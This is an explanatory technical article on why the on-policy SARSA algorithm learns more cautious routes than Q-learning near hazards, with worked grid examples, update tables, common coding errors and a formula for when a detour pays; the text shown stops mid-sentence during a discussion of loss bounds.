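# Why SARSA learns cautious behaviour in dangerous environments

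## Background: action values, exploration and two ways to learn

SARSA, introduced in 1994, is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. It differs by a single term from Q-learning, a slightly older algorithm. That term affects what each algorithm learns near danger. On a standard test grid with a cliff along one side, Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, while SARSA learns a longer path further from the cliff.

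### A grid with a pit

The floor below has twelve squares. S is the start, G is the goal, and the two squares marked X are an open pit. A and B are ordinary squares beside the pit.

```
.  .  .  .
.  A  B  .
S  X  X  G
```

The *agent* is the program that chooses the moves. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the square it occupies, and an *action* is a move up, down, left or right. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is −1 for an ordinary move and −100 for a move into the pit. An *episode* is one attempt, from S until the agent reaches the goal or falls. The route along the edge (up, right, right, right, down) takes five moves, for a total reward of −5. The route along the top row takes seven moves, for a total of −7.

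The agent's task is to make the total reward over an episode as large as possible. Most formulations weight that total by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive:

total = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a fall on the tenth move from now counts as −100 × 0.9⁹, or about −39, so a low discount factor gives distant hazards little weight. The figures in this section use γ = 1, so rewards are not discounted.

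A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the edge route" is a policy, and so is "take the edge route, but occasionally make a random move". The difference between these two policies largely explains why SARSA learns cautious behaviour.

An agent that knows every reward and transition probability can calculate the best policy without taking a step. This method, dynamic programming, was in textbooks by 1962. In his short memoir *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins, the inventor of Q-learning, describes the question that led him away from it: what if a small animal lived inside the problem and did not know its structure? The animal would see one state at a time, choose an action, receive a reward and move to another state, so it could learn about the pit only by falling in.

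Instead of a map, the agent builds up a table of action values. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the estimated total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following some stated policy, so it depends on that policy. For example, if the agent steps right from square A and never makes a random move afterwards, it passes through B, reaches the square above the goal and steps down, for a total of −3. Now suppose its policy includes occasional random moves, and it has stepped right from A forty times. Thirty-nine times it went on to the goal for −3. Once, on B, a random move took it down into the pit, for −101. The average is −218/40, or −5.45. Both −3 and −5.45 are correct, because they are values of the same action under different policies.

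To estimate an action value from experience, the agent keeps a running approximation of that average. After each try, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new number, the *update target*. The *step size*, α, is the fraction of the gap that it closes. With α = 0.1, an estimate of −3 that meets an outcome of −101 drops to −12.8. After ten uneventful crossings, it has climbed back to about −6.4. A learned value near a hazard can therefore be well above or below the long-run average, depending on how recently the agent fell. SARSA and Q-learning update after each step rather than waiting for the end of the episode. Both build the update target from one reward plus a current estimate for the next state, but they differ in how they choose that estimate.

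### Why the agent has to explore

The *greedy action* in a state is the one with the highest current action value. An agent that always takes it can get stuck on a worse route. Suppose every action value starts at −20 and the agent's first successful attempt follows the top row. The values along that route rise towards their true levels, −7 at the start and higher further along, while the values of untried actions stay at −20. The agent then repeats the top row forever and never discovers that the edge route is two moves shorter. Sutton and Barto (2018) write in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that any method guaranteed to find optimal behaviour in the general case must at minimum keep updating every pair of state and action.

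One could instead start the values too high, so that every untried action looks better than it is and the agent tries them all. Watkins considers this for his teaching example, a grid of 500 by 500 squares with a "puddle" of negative rewards and a target beyond it. He says that it works there but makes the agent pathologically exploratory, which is undesirable in larger problems. With low starting values and a modest amount of random movement, his Q-learning agent forms what he calls path habits, which are suboptimal paths that it keeps reusing. He concludes that reinforcement learning supplies "half an algorithm" and that controlling exploration is the other half.

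The most common form of control, and the one that nearly all the SARSA experiments use, is the *ε-greedy policy*. With probability 1−ε the agent takes the greedy action. With probability ε, the *exploration rate*, it picks uniformly at random from all the actions, the greedy one included. For ε = 0.1 and four actions the probabilities are:

- greedy action: 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925
- each other action: 0.1/4 = 0.025

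With four actions, an exploration rate of 10% therefore means that the agent departs from its greedy action on 7.5% of moves, because a quarter of the random picks land on the greedy action anyway. Over a five-move route, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.925⁵, or about 32%. If a programmer leaves the greedy action out of the random draw, its probability falls from 0.925 to 0.9 and that of each other action rises from 0.025 to 0.033, so the agent accidentally steps into any given hazard a third more often. Sutton and Barto include the greedy action in the draw. In one of their examples, with two actions and ε = 0.1, the less favoured action keeps a minimum probability of 5%.

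The agent explores at random, regardless of the consequences. On square B, once "down" is no longer the greedy action, the agent still picks it with probability 0.025, however often it has visited the square and however low the action's value has fallen. That is one visit in forty, the rate used in the tally above. In forty visits we should also expect two random moves up or left, which the tally left out and which waste a couple of moves each. Since learning how bad the pit is doesn't make a slip less likely, the agent can only reduce the number of fatal slips by spending less time on squares where they can happen.

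### The policy that acts and the policy whose value is learned

An ε-greedy agent on this floor has two policies. The policy it follows includes some random moves, while its greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value. Since an action value always refers to some policy, the designer has to decide which of the two the table should describe.

*On-policy* learning estimates the value of the policy that generates the behaviour, including its exploration. For an on-policy learner on the edge route, the estimate for "right" on square A approaches about −5.45. *Off-policy* learning estimates the value of one policy, usually the greedy one, while the agent follows another. An off-policy learner's estimate for the same action in the same square approaches −3, even though the agent may fall into the pit just as often while learning. A fall lowers the value of "down" on B, but that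 does not affect the value of "right" on A, because the greedy policy would never step down from B.

SARSA is the standard on-policy method of this kind and Q-learning the standard off-policy one. SARSA's update uses the next action the agent has selected, whereas Q-learning's uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends to reasoning models, still covers the two in one section.

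An advantage of off-policy learning is that the agent can learn the best policy however erratically it behaves, provided it tries every action in every state often enough. In Q-learning, the agent's behaviour determines which state-action pairs get updated but does not otherwise affect the final values. In on-policy learning, changing the exploration rate also changes the correct values, because it changes the policy they describe.

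Whether a method is on-policy or off-policy depends on which policy the agent follows and which it learns about, rather than on a particular formula. A variant called *Expected SARSA* replaces the sampled next action with an average over all next actions, weighted by a policy. If the weights come from the ε-greedy policy the agent follows, the method is on-policy. If they come from the greedy policy, Sutton and Barto point out, the method is exactly Q-learning. An algorithm's name is therefore a fairly poor guide to how it will behave near a hazard, and it is more useful to know which policy's future actions it averages over.

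### Where the two algorithms came from

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, the earlier of the two methods, in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The thesis recast reinforcement learning as dynamic programming that an agent carries out incrementally, without a model of its environment. It included a sketch of a proof that Q-learning converges, and Watkins and Peter Dayan published a full proof in 1992.

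SARSA also came out of Cambridge, where Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced it as "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning" in a technical report on training neural networks with Q-learning and related methods. They tested it on a simulated robot with limited sensors that had to find its way to a goal among obstacles, and reported that it was more robust than the standard Q-learning update. They do not claim in the abstract that the robot drove more carefully, so the abstract is not evidence for the later claim about caution. Sutton and Barto trace the idea to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1986, a scheme for passing credit back along chains of rules, whose modern form is nearly identical to one-step SARSA once simplified.

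Richard Sutton gave SARSA its present name, which spells out what the algorithm needs for one update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. O'Reilly's *SARSA*, a chapter from a book on deep reinforcement learning, notes that Rummery and Niranjan preferred their own label, and Rummery (1995) still used "Modified Q-Learning" in his thesis. The short name was in print by 1996, when Sutton's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* used it for a set of experiments and credited the method to Rummery and Niranjan.

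One of those experiments, the "puddle world", included a hazard. The agent crosses a square region containing two puddles, with a penalty of 1 per step and, inside a puddle, an extra penalty of 400 times its distance from the nearest edge. Sutton's illustrated run used ε = 0.1, and every move was subject to a little random noise. He was testing whether the method could handle continuous states, where no table is possible, and found that it could. He did not set out to measure how far the agent stayed from the puddles.

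SARSA is often described as more conservative than off-policy methods because its action values account for its own exploratory mistakes. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of an online AI textbook at artint.info, explains that an off-policy learner that explores does not learn the value of the policy it is following. Ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous when there are large negative rewards. An on-policy learner takes the penalties from exploration into account and can improve its policy accordingly.

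Calling SARSA "conservative" can mislead, because it estimates an average return, with no separate term for risk and no special treatment of disasters. On square A, one fall in forty lowers the value of "right" from −3 to −5.45, about as much as two and a half extra steps would. Whether the agent leaves the edge therefore depends on how much the pit's penalty lowers the values of the squares before it, and on how long the way round is.

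## How the SARSA update carries danger back to earlier states

The pit's penalty reaches the squares before it one entry of the table at a time, because each step of learning changes a single action value. In the form that Sutton and Barto give it, the whole SARSA algorithm fits in nine lines:

```
1  fill the table Q(s, a); in terminal states set Q to 0
2  for each episode:
3      s ← start state
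4      choose a in s with the ε-greedy policy
5      repeat until s is terminal:
6          carry out a; observe reward r and next state s′
7          choose a′ in s′ with the ε-greedy policy
8          Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
9          s ← s′;  a ← a′
```

The starting values in line 1 can be anything, except in *terminal* states, which end an episode. Those values must be zero because no reward can follow. Lines 3 and 4 put the agent on its start square and choose its first move, which line 6 carries out. In line 7 the agent commits to its next move before learning from the last one, and line 8 uses that next move in the update target. Line 9 then makes it the current move, so line 6 carries it out on the next pass through the loop.

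One random draw decides both what the agent does next and what it learns about the move it has just made. If the agent is beside a pit and draws "down", SARSA first updates the value of the move that brought it there, and then the agent falls.

When a move ends the episode, there is no next action and the target is just the reward. Bloch (2011), in *Temporal Second Difference Traces*, writes this out as a separate rule and notes that it is the same for on-policy and off-policy learners. For any other move, SARSA, Q-learning and Expected SARSA all apply the same correction,

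Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ target − Q(s, a) ]

and differ only in the term for the next state:

- SARSA: target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)
- Q-learning: target = r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)
- Expected SARSA: target = r + γ Σᵦ π(b | s′) Q(s′, b)

Here b runs over all the actions available in s′, and π(b | s′) is the probability that the policy picks b there. Only SARSA's update requires a′, so a program for either of the other two methods can choose the next action after updating.

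### One update beside a cliff

Suppose the agent moves onto a square beside a cliff and receives a reward of −1. The table already holds values for the new square of −10 for right, −12 for up, −12 for left and −100 for down, so the greedy action is "right". As before, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1.

Q-learning's target for the move is −1 + (−10) = −11, whatever the agent does next. SARSA's target depends on the draw:

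| Next action | Probability | SARSA's target |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.925 | −11 |
| up or left | 0.05 | −13 |
| down | 0.025 | −101 |

These targets have a mean of −13.35 and a standard deviation of about 14. Expected SARSA calculates the mean directly, so its target is always −13.35. This is 2.35 points lower than Q-learning's target of −11. The risk of stepping off the cliff accounts for 2.25 points of the difference, and the moves wasted on "up" and "left" account for the other 0.1.

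Q-learning and SARSA learn equally fast that stepping off the cliff is bad, because the fall ends the episode and the target for "down" is −100 under either rule. They differ in the update for the previous square. Q-learning uses the maximum value over the next actions, which excludes the low value of "down", while SARSA uses the value of the next action it samples, which is occasionally "down".

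*Worksheet #7* (2023), a set of solved exercises from an introductory university course, traces the SARSA update through three episodes. From state B the agent can move to state D for no reward. In D, one action gives a reward of 4 and the other a reward of −100, and both end the episode. All values start at 0, with α = 0.1. The exercise specifies the agent's moves in advance, so the agent gets the 4 in the first episode and the −100 in the next two.

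| After episode | Costly action in D, both algorithms | Move from B to D, SARSA | Move from B to D, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −19 | −1 | 0.076 |

Q-learning's estimate for the move into D rises, even though the agent has just lost 100 there twice. This is correct for an estimate of the best possible return, because an agent that never slips would get 4.

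SARSA's estimate falls only in the third episode. When the agent first drew the bad action, that action's entry in the table was still 0, and line 8 used that 0 to update B before the agent received the loss. By the second draw, the entry was −10. After a first fall, one-step SARSA therefore can't lower its estimate for the preceding square until the agent draws the same action again, which takes forty further visits on average with four actions and ε = 0.1. Expected SARSA includes the bad action in its average on the next visit, whichever action the agent draws.

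The worksheet's agent can also move from B to a harmless state C, which leads to a total of 3 if it plays perfectly. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the unfavoured one 5% of the time. Its average return is then 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2 through D and 2.95 through C. Given enough episodes, SARSA comes to prefer C, while Q-learning prefers D.

### Back along the ledge

On a longer stretch of cliff, the same step repeats from square to square. For example, a ledge might have four squares, numbered 1 to 4 in the direction of travel, with the cliff below each. Square 4 is the one from the example above, and the ground beyond it is safe. At square 1, the agent can instead turn onto a path away from the cliff, an action with a value of −18.

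Let the agent already know that "down" is worth −100 on every square, but let its values for "right" start at what they would be if it never slipped: −13, −12, −11 and −10. To keep the arithmetic short, "up" and "left" on squares 2 to 4 always stand two points below "right", as they do in the example. If x is the value of "right" on the next square, the average target is

−1 + 0.925x + 0.05(x − 2) + 0.025(−100) = 0.975x − 3.6

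The table below shows how Expected SARSA updates its values as the agent walks the ledge three times. The step size α is 1, so each update replaces the old value with its target.

| Walks along the ledge | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.00 | −12.00 | −11.00 | −10 |
| 1 | −15.30 | −14.33 | −13.35 | −10 |
| 2 | −17.57 | −16.62 | −13.35 | −10 |
| 3 | −19.80 | −16.62 | −13.35 | −10 |

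After one walk, the value of "right" on square 1 includes only the risk of slipping on square 2. The second walk adds the risk on square 3, and the third adds the risk on square 4. "Right" on square 1 is then worth −19.80, less than the −18 of the side path, so the greedy action is now to turn off at square 1. Under Q-learning the value stays at −13 however many times the agent walks the ledge or falls from it, because each update computes −1 + (−12).

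Each ledge square in this table adds only 2 to 2.5 points of risk to the ordinary penalty for a move, but the agent changes course when the total penalty along the ledge exceeds that of the detour. After that, the ledge's risks mostly stop lowering the values of squares before the junction. The target for a square just before square 1 is now based mainly on the side path's value of −18, and the risks on squares 2 to 4 affect it only through the occasional random step to the right.

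artint.info gives computed values for a small domain in which the same reversal occurs. From the starting state, "up" leads to a state where random moves are very dangerous. Q-learning values "up" at 23.28 and "right" at 19.48. SARSA, for an agent that makes 20% of its moves at random, values them at 7.9 and 9.27. All the values are lower under SARSA, but "up" loses more than "right" does, so the order changes.

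One-step updates move this information slowly. In Sutton and Barto's example, an agent wanders through an empty grid to a rewarding square. One-step SARSA then changes only the last action value on the path, while a version with a ten-step target changes the last ten. A penalty spreads the same way, so with a ten-step target, a single fall lowers the values of the fatal move and the nine before it.

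An *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent moves, can also speed up learning by letting one surprise correct many earlier values at once. In Bloch's account, the on-policy version, Sarsa(λ), can keep a move in the record for as long as the episode runs, while the standard off-policy version, Watkins' Q(λ), erases the record whenever the agent takes an action that looks worse than the best one. A random step off a cliff is such an action, so Q(λ) erases the approach to the edge just before the penalty arrives.

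### The noise in the sampled target

SARSA and Expected SARSA aim at the same average, but SARSA gets there by way of −11s and an occasional −101. Suppose the estimate for the move onto the example square stands exactly at its correct mean, −13.35, and the agent then draws "down". With α = 0.5 the new estimate is

−13.35 + 0.5 × (−101 + 13.35) ≈ −57

With α = 0.1 it is about −22. If the agent keeps making the same move and draws "right" after each one, the first estimate takes four visits to return to about −14.

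The agent may not keep making the same move, though. With a value of −57, the move is no longer greedy wherever there is a reasonable alternative, so the agent makes it only when a random draw selects it, on one visit in forty. Four good samples then take around 160 visits. During that time the agent avoids a square that might be worth using on its long-run average. Some of a SARSA agent's caution early in training can come from one unlucky draw with a large step size.

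The agent also often underestimates the danger. While it stays on the edge and draws no "down", its estimate for the move settles near −11.1, almost the same as Q-learning's. With α = 0.5, a few safe visits erase most of a fall's effect on the estimate, which then stays too high until the next fall.

A fixed step size never removes this scatter. If the values on the next square stay put, the estimate ends up varying around its mean with a standard deviation of

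14 × √(α / (2 − α))

which is about 8 for α = 0.5, 3.2 for α = 0.1 and 1 for α = 0.01. The whole effect of exploration on this value is 2.35 points, so even at α = 0.1 the noise is larger than the signal. *Worksheet #7* draws the theoretical conclusion: with a constant step size the variance does not shrink to zero, so the estimates cannot converge, and a proof of convergence needs step sizes that decline at a suitable rate.

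Van Hasselt (2011), in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, works out where the noise is worst. The SARSA and Expected SARSA targets have the same bias. For γ = 1, the gap between their variances is

Σᵦ π(b | s′) Q(s′, b)² − ( Σᵦ π(b | s′) Q(s′, b) )²

averaged over the possible next states. This is the variance of the next state's action values, weighted by how often the agent picks each. It is zero only if every action there has the same value, and it grows with the spread of the values and with the amount of exploration. On the example square it comes to about 197. If "down" were worth −12 like "up" and "left", it would be about 0.3. SARSA's target is thus hundreds of times more variable beside a cliff than on open ground, which is awkward, since the cliff is where one most wants an accurate value.

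In a deterministic environment, Expected SARSA's updates have no variance. *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) points out that the method can then use a step size of 1, as in the ledge table. Van Hasselt adds that SARSA needs a step size below 1 even there, to average over the randomness in its own policy. Expected SARSA has to sum over all actions at every step, but this takes little computation when there are only four, and I expect few readers would object to it in exchange for less noisy updates. *ES-C51* (2025), which brings Expected SARSA into learning with neural networks, starts from the observation that updating on the action actually taken often yields safer policies but makes the updates noisy.

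### With exploration switched off

If ε = 0, the agent always chooses the greedy action, so SARSA's Q(s′, a′) is the maximum Q-value in s′. Expected SARSA's average puts all its weight on that same value, so both methods have the same target as Q-learning. SARSA is then no more cautious about the cliff than Q-learning, because its extra caution came from the random moves.

Sutton and Barto's book includes an exercise on whether SARSA and Q-learning then become the same algorithm, and published answers disagree. The University of Oslo's *INF3490 exercise answers* (2014) call the two equivalent. *Worksheet #7* says they differ because SARSA chooses its next action before the update, whereas Q-learning chooses afterwards, from the updated table.

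With greedy selection and a table of values, it matters whether the agent chooses its next action before or after the update only when its last action left it in the same state, as when it walks into a wall. In the forum thread *Are Q-learning and SARSA with greedy selection equivalent*, Mouscellaneous argues that the order should make no difference, because the update changes a value in the old state and the agent chooses its action in the new one. Another participant points out the exception. Suppose "up" is worth −5 and "left" −5.2, and "up" leads into a wall, for a reward of −1. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, both algorithms lower "up" to −5.5. Q-learning then picks "left", but SARSA chose "up" again before the update, so it hits the wall a second time.

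The strict answer to the exercise is no, but the two algorithms behave identically on a floor where every move leads to a different square, provided they break ties in the same way. With a neural network, the order can matter everywhere because one update shifts the values of many states. Setting ε = 0 is still a poor choice for learning because the agent would no longer explore.

### Coding errors that remove or distort the caution

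The algorithms differ by a single term, so a small coding error can remove the difference while the program still runs and the agent still reaches the goal. A programmer can check for this with the example square by entering its four action values by hand, moving the agent onto it a few thousand times without saving the updates, and looking at the targets.

| Code | Targets for the move onto the square | What shows in training |
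|---|---|---|
| Correct SARSA | −11, −13 and −101, mean −13.35 | Values beside the cliff fall as ε rises |
| Maximum in the target | −11 every time | Values beside the cliff do not respond to ε; the greedy path follows the edge |
| Next action in the target drawn greedily | −11 every time | The same, although the formula in the code looks like SARSA's |
| Next action in the target drawn uniformly at random | Mean −34.5 | Values far too low; very long detours |
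| Value of +60 left in the pit's terminal state | "Down" heads for −40 instead of −100, and the mean for the move onto the square rises to −11.85 | Too little caution near that pit, perhaps normal caution near others |

The errors in the third and fourth rows come from choosing the next action with a policy other than the one the agent follows. A programmer can make this mistake by writing a learning loop that calls a function meant for testing the trained agent with exploration off. The reinforcement learning library coax takes the policy for Expected SARSA's target as a separate setting, so a user who supplies a greedy policy there gets Q-learning instead. Stored experience raises a related problem because the recorded next action may come from an older policy.

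A milder version is to draw a′ for the update and then draw again from the same ε-greedy policy to choose the actual move. This breaks the link between lines 7 and 6 of the algorithm, but the average target is unchanged, so a tabular agent still learns to be cautious.

Terminal values are most likely to be wrong when a program initialises the whole table with random or optimistic numbers. The agent never acts in a terminal state, so no update corrects its value. If all terminal states hold the same wrong value and γ = 1, every action value shifts by the same amount and the route does not change, which makes the mistake hard to notice. The mistake does harm when the pit and the goal hold different values, or when γ is below 1. The coax library avoids the problem by multiplying the next-state term by zero at the end of an episode.

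Some simulators return the agent to the start square automatically when an episode ends. If the program treats that square as the next state, it adds the value of a whole new attempt to the reward for reaching the goal. With γ = 1 and a negative reward for every move, the values then decrease without limit, which shows up as a steady decline in a plot of the start square's value over time. In the standard cliff-walking task, only the goal is terminal. A fall sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode, so the target after a fall should include the start square's value.

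## Calculating when the safer route is worth its extra length

On the ledge in the previous section, the agent took the side path once the total risk of falling over several squares outweighed the path's extra length. For a slightly simplified ledge, a short formula gives the point at which this happens, so a programmer can predict, before running SARSA, which route it will settle on.

### The value of a hazardous corridor

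An agent walks along a corridor of k squares with a pit along one side. One of its four actions leads into the pit, and the other three move it forward, a simplification that ignores the wasted moves of a real grid. An ε-greedy agent whose greedy action is "forward" therefore falls with probability q = ε/4 on each square. Each step forward gives a reward of −1. A fall gives −C instead and ends the episode. As before, γ = 1.

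Let V_k be the agent's average total reward from the start of a corridor with k squares. On the first square it either falls or pays 1 and faces a corridor one square shorter:

V_k = −qC + (1−q)(−1 + V_{k−1}), with V_0 = 0

Each square the agent reaches therefore costs it qC + (1−q) on average. It certainly reaches the first square, reaches the second with probability 1−q, the third with probability (1−q)², and so on. Adding these up gives

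V_k = −[qC + (1−q)] × [1 + (1−q) + … + (1−q)^(k−1)]

The second bracket is a geometric series, equal to (1 − (1−q)^k)/q, so

**V_k = −(1 − (1−q)^k) × ((1−q)/q + C)**

For k = 10, C = 100 and ε = 0.1, q is 0.025. The agent has a 22.4% chance of falling along the corridor, and its value is −0.2237 × (39 + 100), or about −31.1. The pit accounts for 22.4 points of this loss and walking for 8.7. The walking part is below 10 because an agent that falls partway doesn't take the remaining steps. An agent that never slips would get −10, which is the value Q-learning learns for the same corridor.

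### How long a detour the agent accepts

A hazard-free path with d extra steps has a value of −(10 + d). Once its estimates are accurate, SARSA chooses that path over the corridor whenever 10 + d is less than 31.1, so it takes a detour of up to 21 extra steps. With ε = 0.01, the corridor's value is about −12.3, and SARSA takes a detour of at most 2 extra steps. Q-learning chooses no detour in either case.

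The table shows the longest detour that pays, in extra steps, for the same corridor of ten squares.

| Exploration rate | C = 20 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 11 | 117 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 21 | 222 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 50 | 538 |

An agent with ε = 0.01 and a penalty of 1,000 is about as cautious as one with ε = 0.1 and a penalty of 100. When slips are rare, a rule of thumb comes close to the exact answer:

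longest worthwhile detour ≈ (ε/4) × k × (C − (k+1)/2)

The safer route is worth taking if it adds fewer than approximately p × n × (C − s) steps, where p is the chance of a slip, n is the number of exposed squares, C is the penalty for a fall, and s is the number of steps that an average fall saves. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2.4 extra steps, and the exact figure is 2.3. At ε = 0.1 it gives 23.6 instead of 21.1, because it doesn't account for the fact that an agent can fall only once per episode.

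The floor plan often fixes the length of the detour, and the programmer wants to know which settings will make the agent take it. For a detour of 4 extra steps, SARSA switches routes at V_10 = −14. With C = 100, this corresponds to ε ≈ 0.017, and below this rate SARSA learns to walk along the pit, just as Q-learning does. With ε fixed at 0.1, the switch occurs at C ≈ 23.6, so with a penalty of 20 the agent still walks along the pit, even though it explores on about one move in ten.

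Saying that SARSA "avoids cliffs" means little without giving the exploration rate, the penalty and the length of the detour, because changing just one of them can change which route it learns.

On the twelve-square floor from the first section, the edge route has two exposed squares, the penalty for falling into the pit is 100, and the top row adds two steps. With V_2 = −4, SARSA switches routes at ε ≈ 0.041, so it takes the top row when ε = 0.1 and the edge when ε = 0.02.

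The prediction is less reliable near a switching point. At ε = 0.02, the ten-square corridor has a value of −14.6 and the 4-step detour −14. Sampling noise in SARSA's estimates can easily exceed this difference of 0.6, so the greedy route may change back and forth during a run. On a real grid, random moves also waste steps on both routes, but more on the longer one, so the longest worthwhile detour at ε = 0.1 is a few steps shorter than predicted.

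The number of hazardous actions also affects how long a detour is worth taking. On a narrow bridge with a drop on both sides, two of the four actions are fatal, so q is ε/2. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the corridor's value is −47.7, and the agent accepts 37 extra steps to avoid the bridge.

Discounting gives less weight to both distant hazards and the later steps of a long detour. With γ = 0.99 and the original corridor, the longest worthwhile detour grows from 21 to 25 extra steps, because the falls all happen within the first ten moves and the extra steps come later.

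The formula doesn't apply to very long corridors, because it assumes that going forward is the agent's best choice on every square. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, a corridor of more than 50 squares is worth less than −100. If there is no other way round, SARSA then learns to step into the pit deliberately, since taking the penalty of 100 at once gives a better return on average than walking the corridor and probably falling anyway. The exploration that makes SARSA take detours can therefore also make it give up sooner than Q-learning, which doesn't step into the pit deliberately until the corridor is longer than 100 squares.

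### The objective that SARSA is solving

The corridor calculation compared two routes by what an agent earns on them while it keeps making random moves. The same comparison can be made over all policies at once. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, define the *exploration-conscious policy* as the one that earns most when a fixed share of its actions is replaced by actions from some other policy π₀. In symbols, it is the policy π that maximises the expected value of

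r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

when the agent acts by the mixture (1−ε)π + επ₀. If π₀ picks uniformly among all actions, the mixture is the ε-greedy policy. The ordinary optimal policy is the special case ε = 0.

In the corridor with a 4-step detour, C = 100 and ε = 0.1, going along the pit is the optimal policy and taking the detour is the exploration-conscious one. Going along the pit earns −10 if the agent executes it perfectly, but −31.1 if a tenth of its moves are random. The detour earns −14 in both cases, ignoring wasted moves.

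Researchers had this idea around the time SARSA appeared. John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, studied Q-learning for agents that never stop exploring. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) describes one of his examples, in which the agent has to choose a policy that acts at random 5% of the time. John found that the agent learns to perform better if the Q-learning update accounts for this restriction.

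Littman and Szepesvári proved that such a rule converges. They replaced the maximum in Q-learning's target with a general operation that summarises the values of the available actions in one number. Their proof requires this operation to be a *non-expansion*, which means the summary never changes by more than the largest change in any action's value. The maximum and fixed weighted averages meet this requirement. The best result available to an agent that must act at random 5% of the time does too, so John's rule finds the best policy among those he permitted. *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1996) applied the same theory to SARSA.

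Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, used the idea to explain why on-policy methods matter, giving the example of a robot that must keep exploring in a dangerous environment. They also give a problem with three states and two actions, "l" and "r", discounted at γ = 0.9. In state y, "r" is worth 75.8 and "l" 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of its actions are exploratory, "l" becomes the better choice, at 58.8 against 58.6, because "r" leads towards a state where a random action can be harmful. The margin is only 0.2, but they note that it can be greater in other environments. In the corridor with a 4-step detour, it is 17 points.

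### Treating exploration as part of the environment

Shani and colleagues show that finding the exploration-conscious policy is equivalent to solving an ordinary decision problem in a slightly modified environment. Suppose a robot has a faulty motor that replaces one command in ten with a random move. A designer would treat the fault as a property of the environment, and even Q-learning would learn to keep the robot away from a pit, since no policy could prevent the slips. Exploration has the same effect on where the agent ends up, so one can model it as part of the environment instead of the agent.

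This gives what they call a *surrogate* decision problem. It has the same states and actions as the original, but different rewards and transition probabilities:

- reward: r_ε(s, a) = (1−ε) r(s, a) + ε × (average reward of a π₀ action in s)
- transitions: P_ε(s′ | s, a) = (1−ε) P(s′ | s, a) + ε × (probability of reaching s′ by a π₀ action in s)

For "forward" in the corridor, with C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the reward becomes

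0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−0.75 − 25) = −3.475

and the agent has a 97.5% chance of reaching the next square. These are the cost per square and the survival probability from the formula for V_k. Shani and colleagues prove the general version, that any policy earns exactly as much in the surrogate problem without exploration as it earns in the original with exploration. The best policy in the surrogate is therefore the exploration-conscious policy in the original, and any method that solves ordinary decision problems can find it.

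In the original problem, Q(s, a) is the value of *taking* action a, while in the surrogate it is the value of *choosing* a, after which the agent may do something else. On the square beside the cliff from the previous section, taking "right" was worth −10, "up" and "left" −12 each, and "down" −100, with an average of −33.5. Choosing "right" is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−33.5) = −12.35, and choosing "down" is worth −93.35. The actions stay in the same order because the value of every action in a state is multiplied by the same 1−ε and then shifted by the same amount.

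### The operator behind the update

To solve either problem with a known model, one can start from a guess at the value of every state and improve it in repeated sweeps. An ordinary sweep replaces each state's value with the best result of looking one step ahead:

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ × (average of v over the next states) ]

T is known as the Bellman optimality operator. Let T^π₀ be the same calculation with the maximum replaced by an average over the actions of π₀. The operator for the surrogate problem is then

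T_ε = (1−ε)T + εT^π₀

With γ = 1 and j squares left in the corridor, T gives −1 + V_{j−1}, and the average over random actions is ¾(−1 + V_{j−1}) − ¼C. Weighting these by 1−ε and ε gives (1−q)(−1 + V_{j−1}) − qC, the recursion that produced the corridor formula.

When γ is below 1, each sweep with T_ε shrinks the largest error in the values to at most γ times its previous size. The sweeps therefore converge to the same values from any starting guess, and acting greedily on those values gives the exploration-conscious policy.

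SARSA gets there without a model. The average of its target over the next action is

r + γ [ (1−ε) maxᵦ Q(s′, b) + ε × (average of Q(s′, b) over all b) ]

which has the same mixture in the brackets. Nobody has to add an objective about exploration to the algorithm, since the ε-greedy draw of the next action already puts the right weight on each term. With a constant ε, Expected SARSA's update matches the rule that John, and later Littman and Szepesvári, had analysed.

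Singh and colleagues prove that one-step SARSA converges under a class of policies that never stop exploring, which includes ε-greedy with a constant ε. The policy it reaches is optimal only for an agent that must keep exploring. Their proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and values stored in a table, so it does not carry over to neural networks.

### A bound on what the caution costs

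The exploration-conscious policy usually earns less than a perfect agent could, partly because the agent takes detours and partly because it still slips. Shani and colleagues bound this loss using a measure of how much harm one random action can do:

L(s) = v\*(s) − (T^π₀ v\*)(s)

Here v\*(s) is the value of state s for an agent that plays perfectly, and the second term is its value if the agent makes one random move and plays perfectly afterwards. L(s) is small where a mistake is easy to undo and large on the edge of a cliff. L is the largest value of L(s) over all states.

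In practice the agent works from estimated values. If these differ from the exploration-conscious values by at most δ, then the agent's loss against the optimum, measured while it is still exploring, is at most

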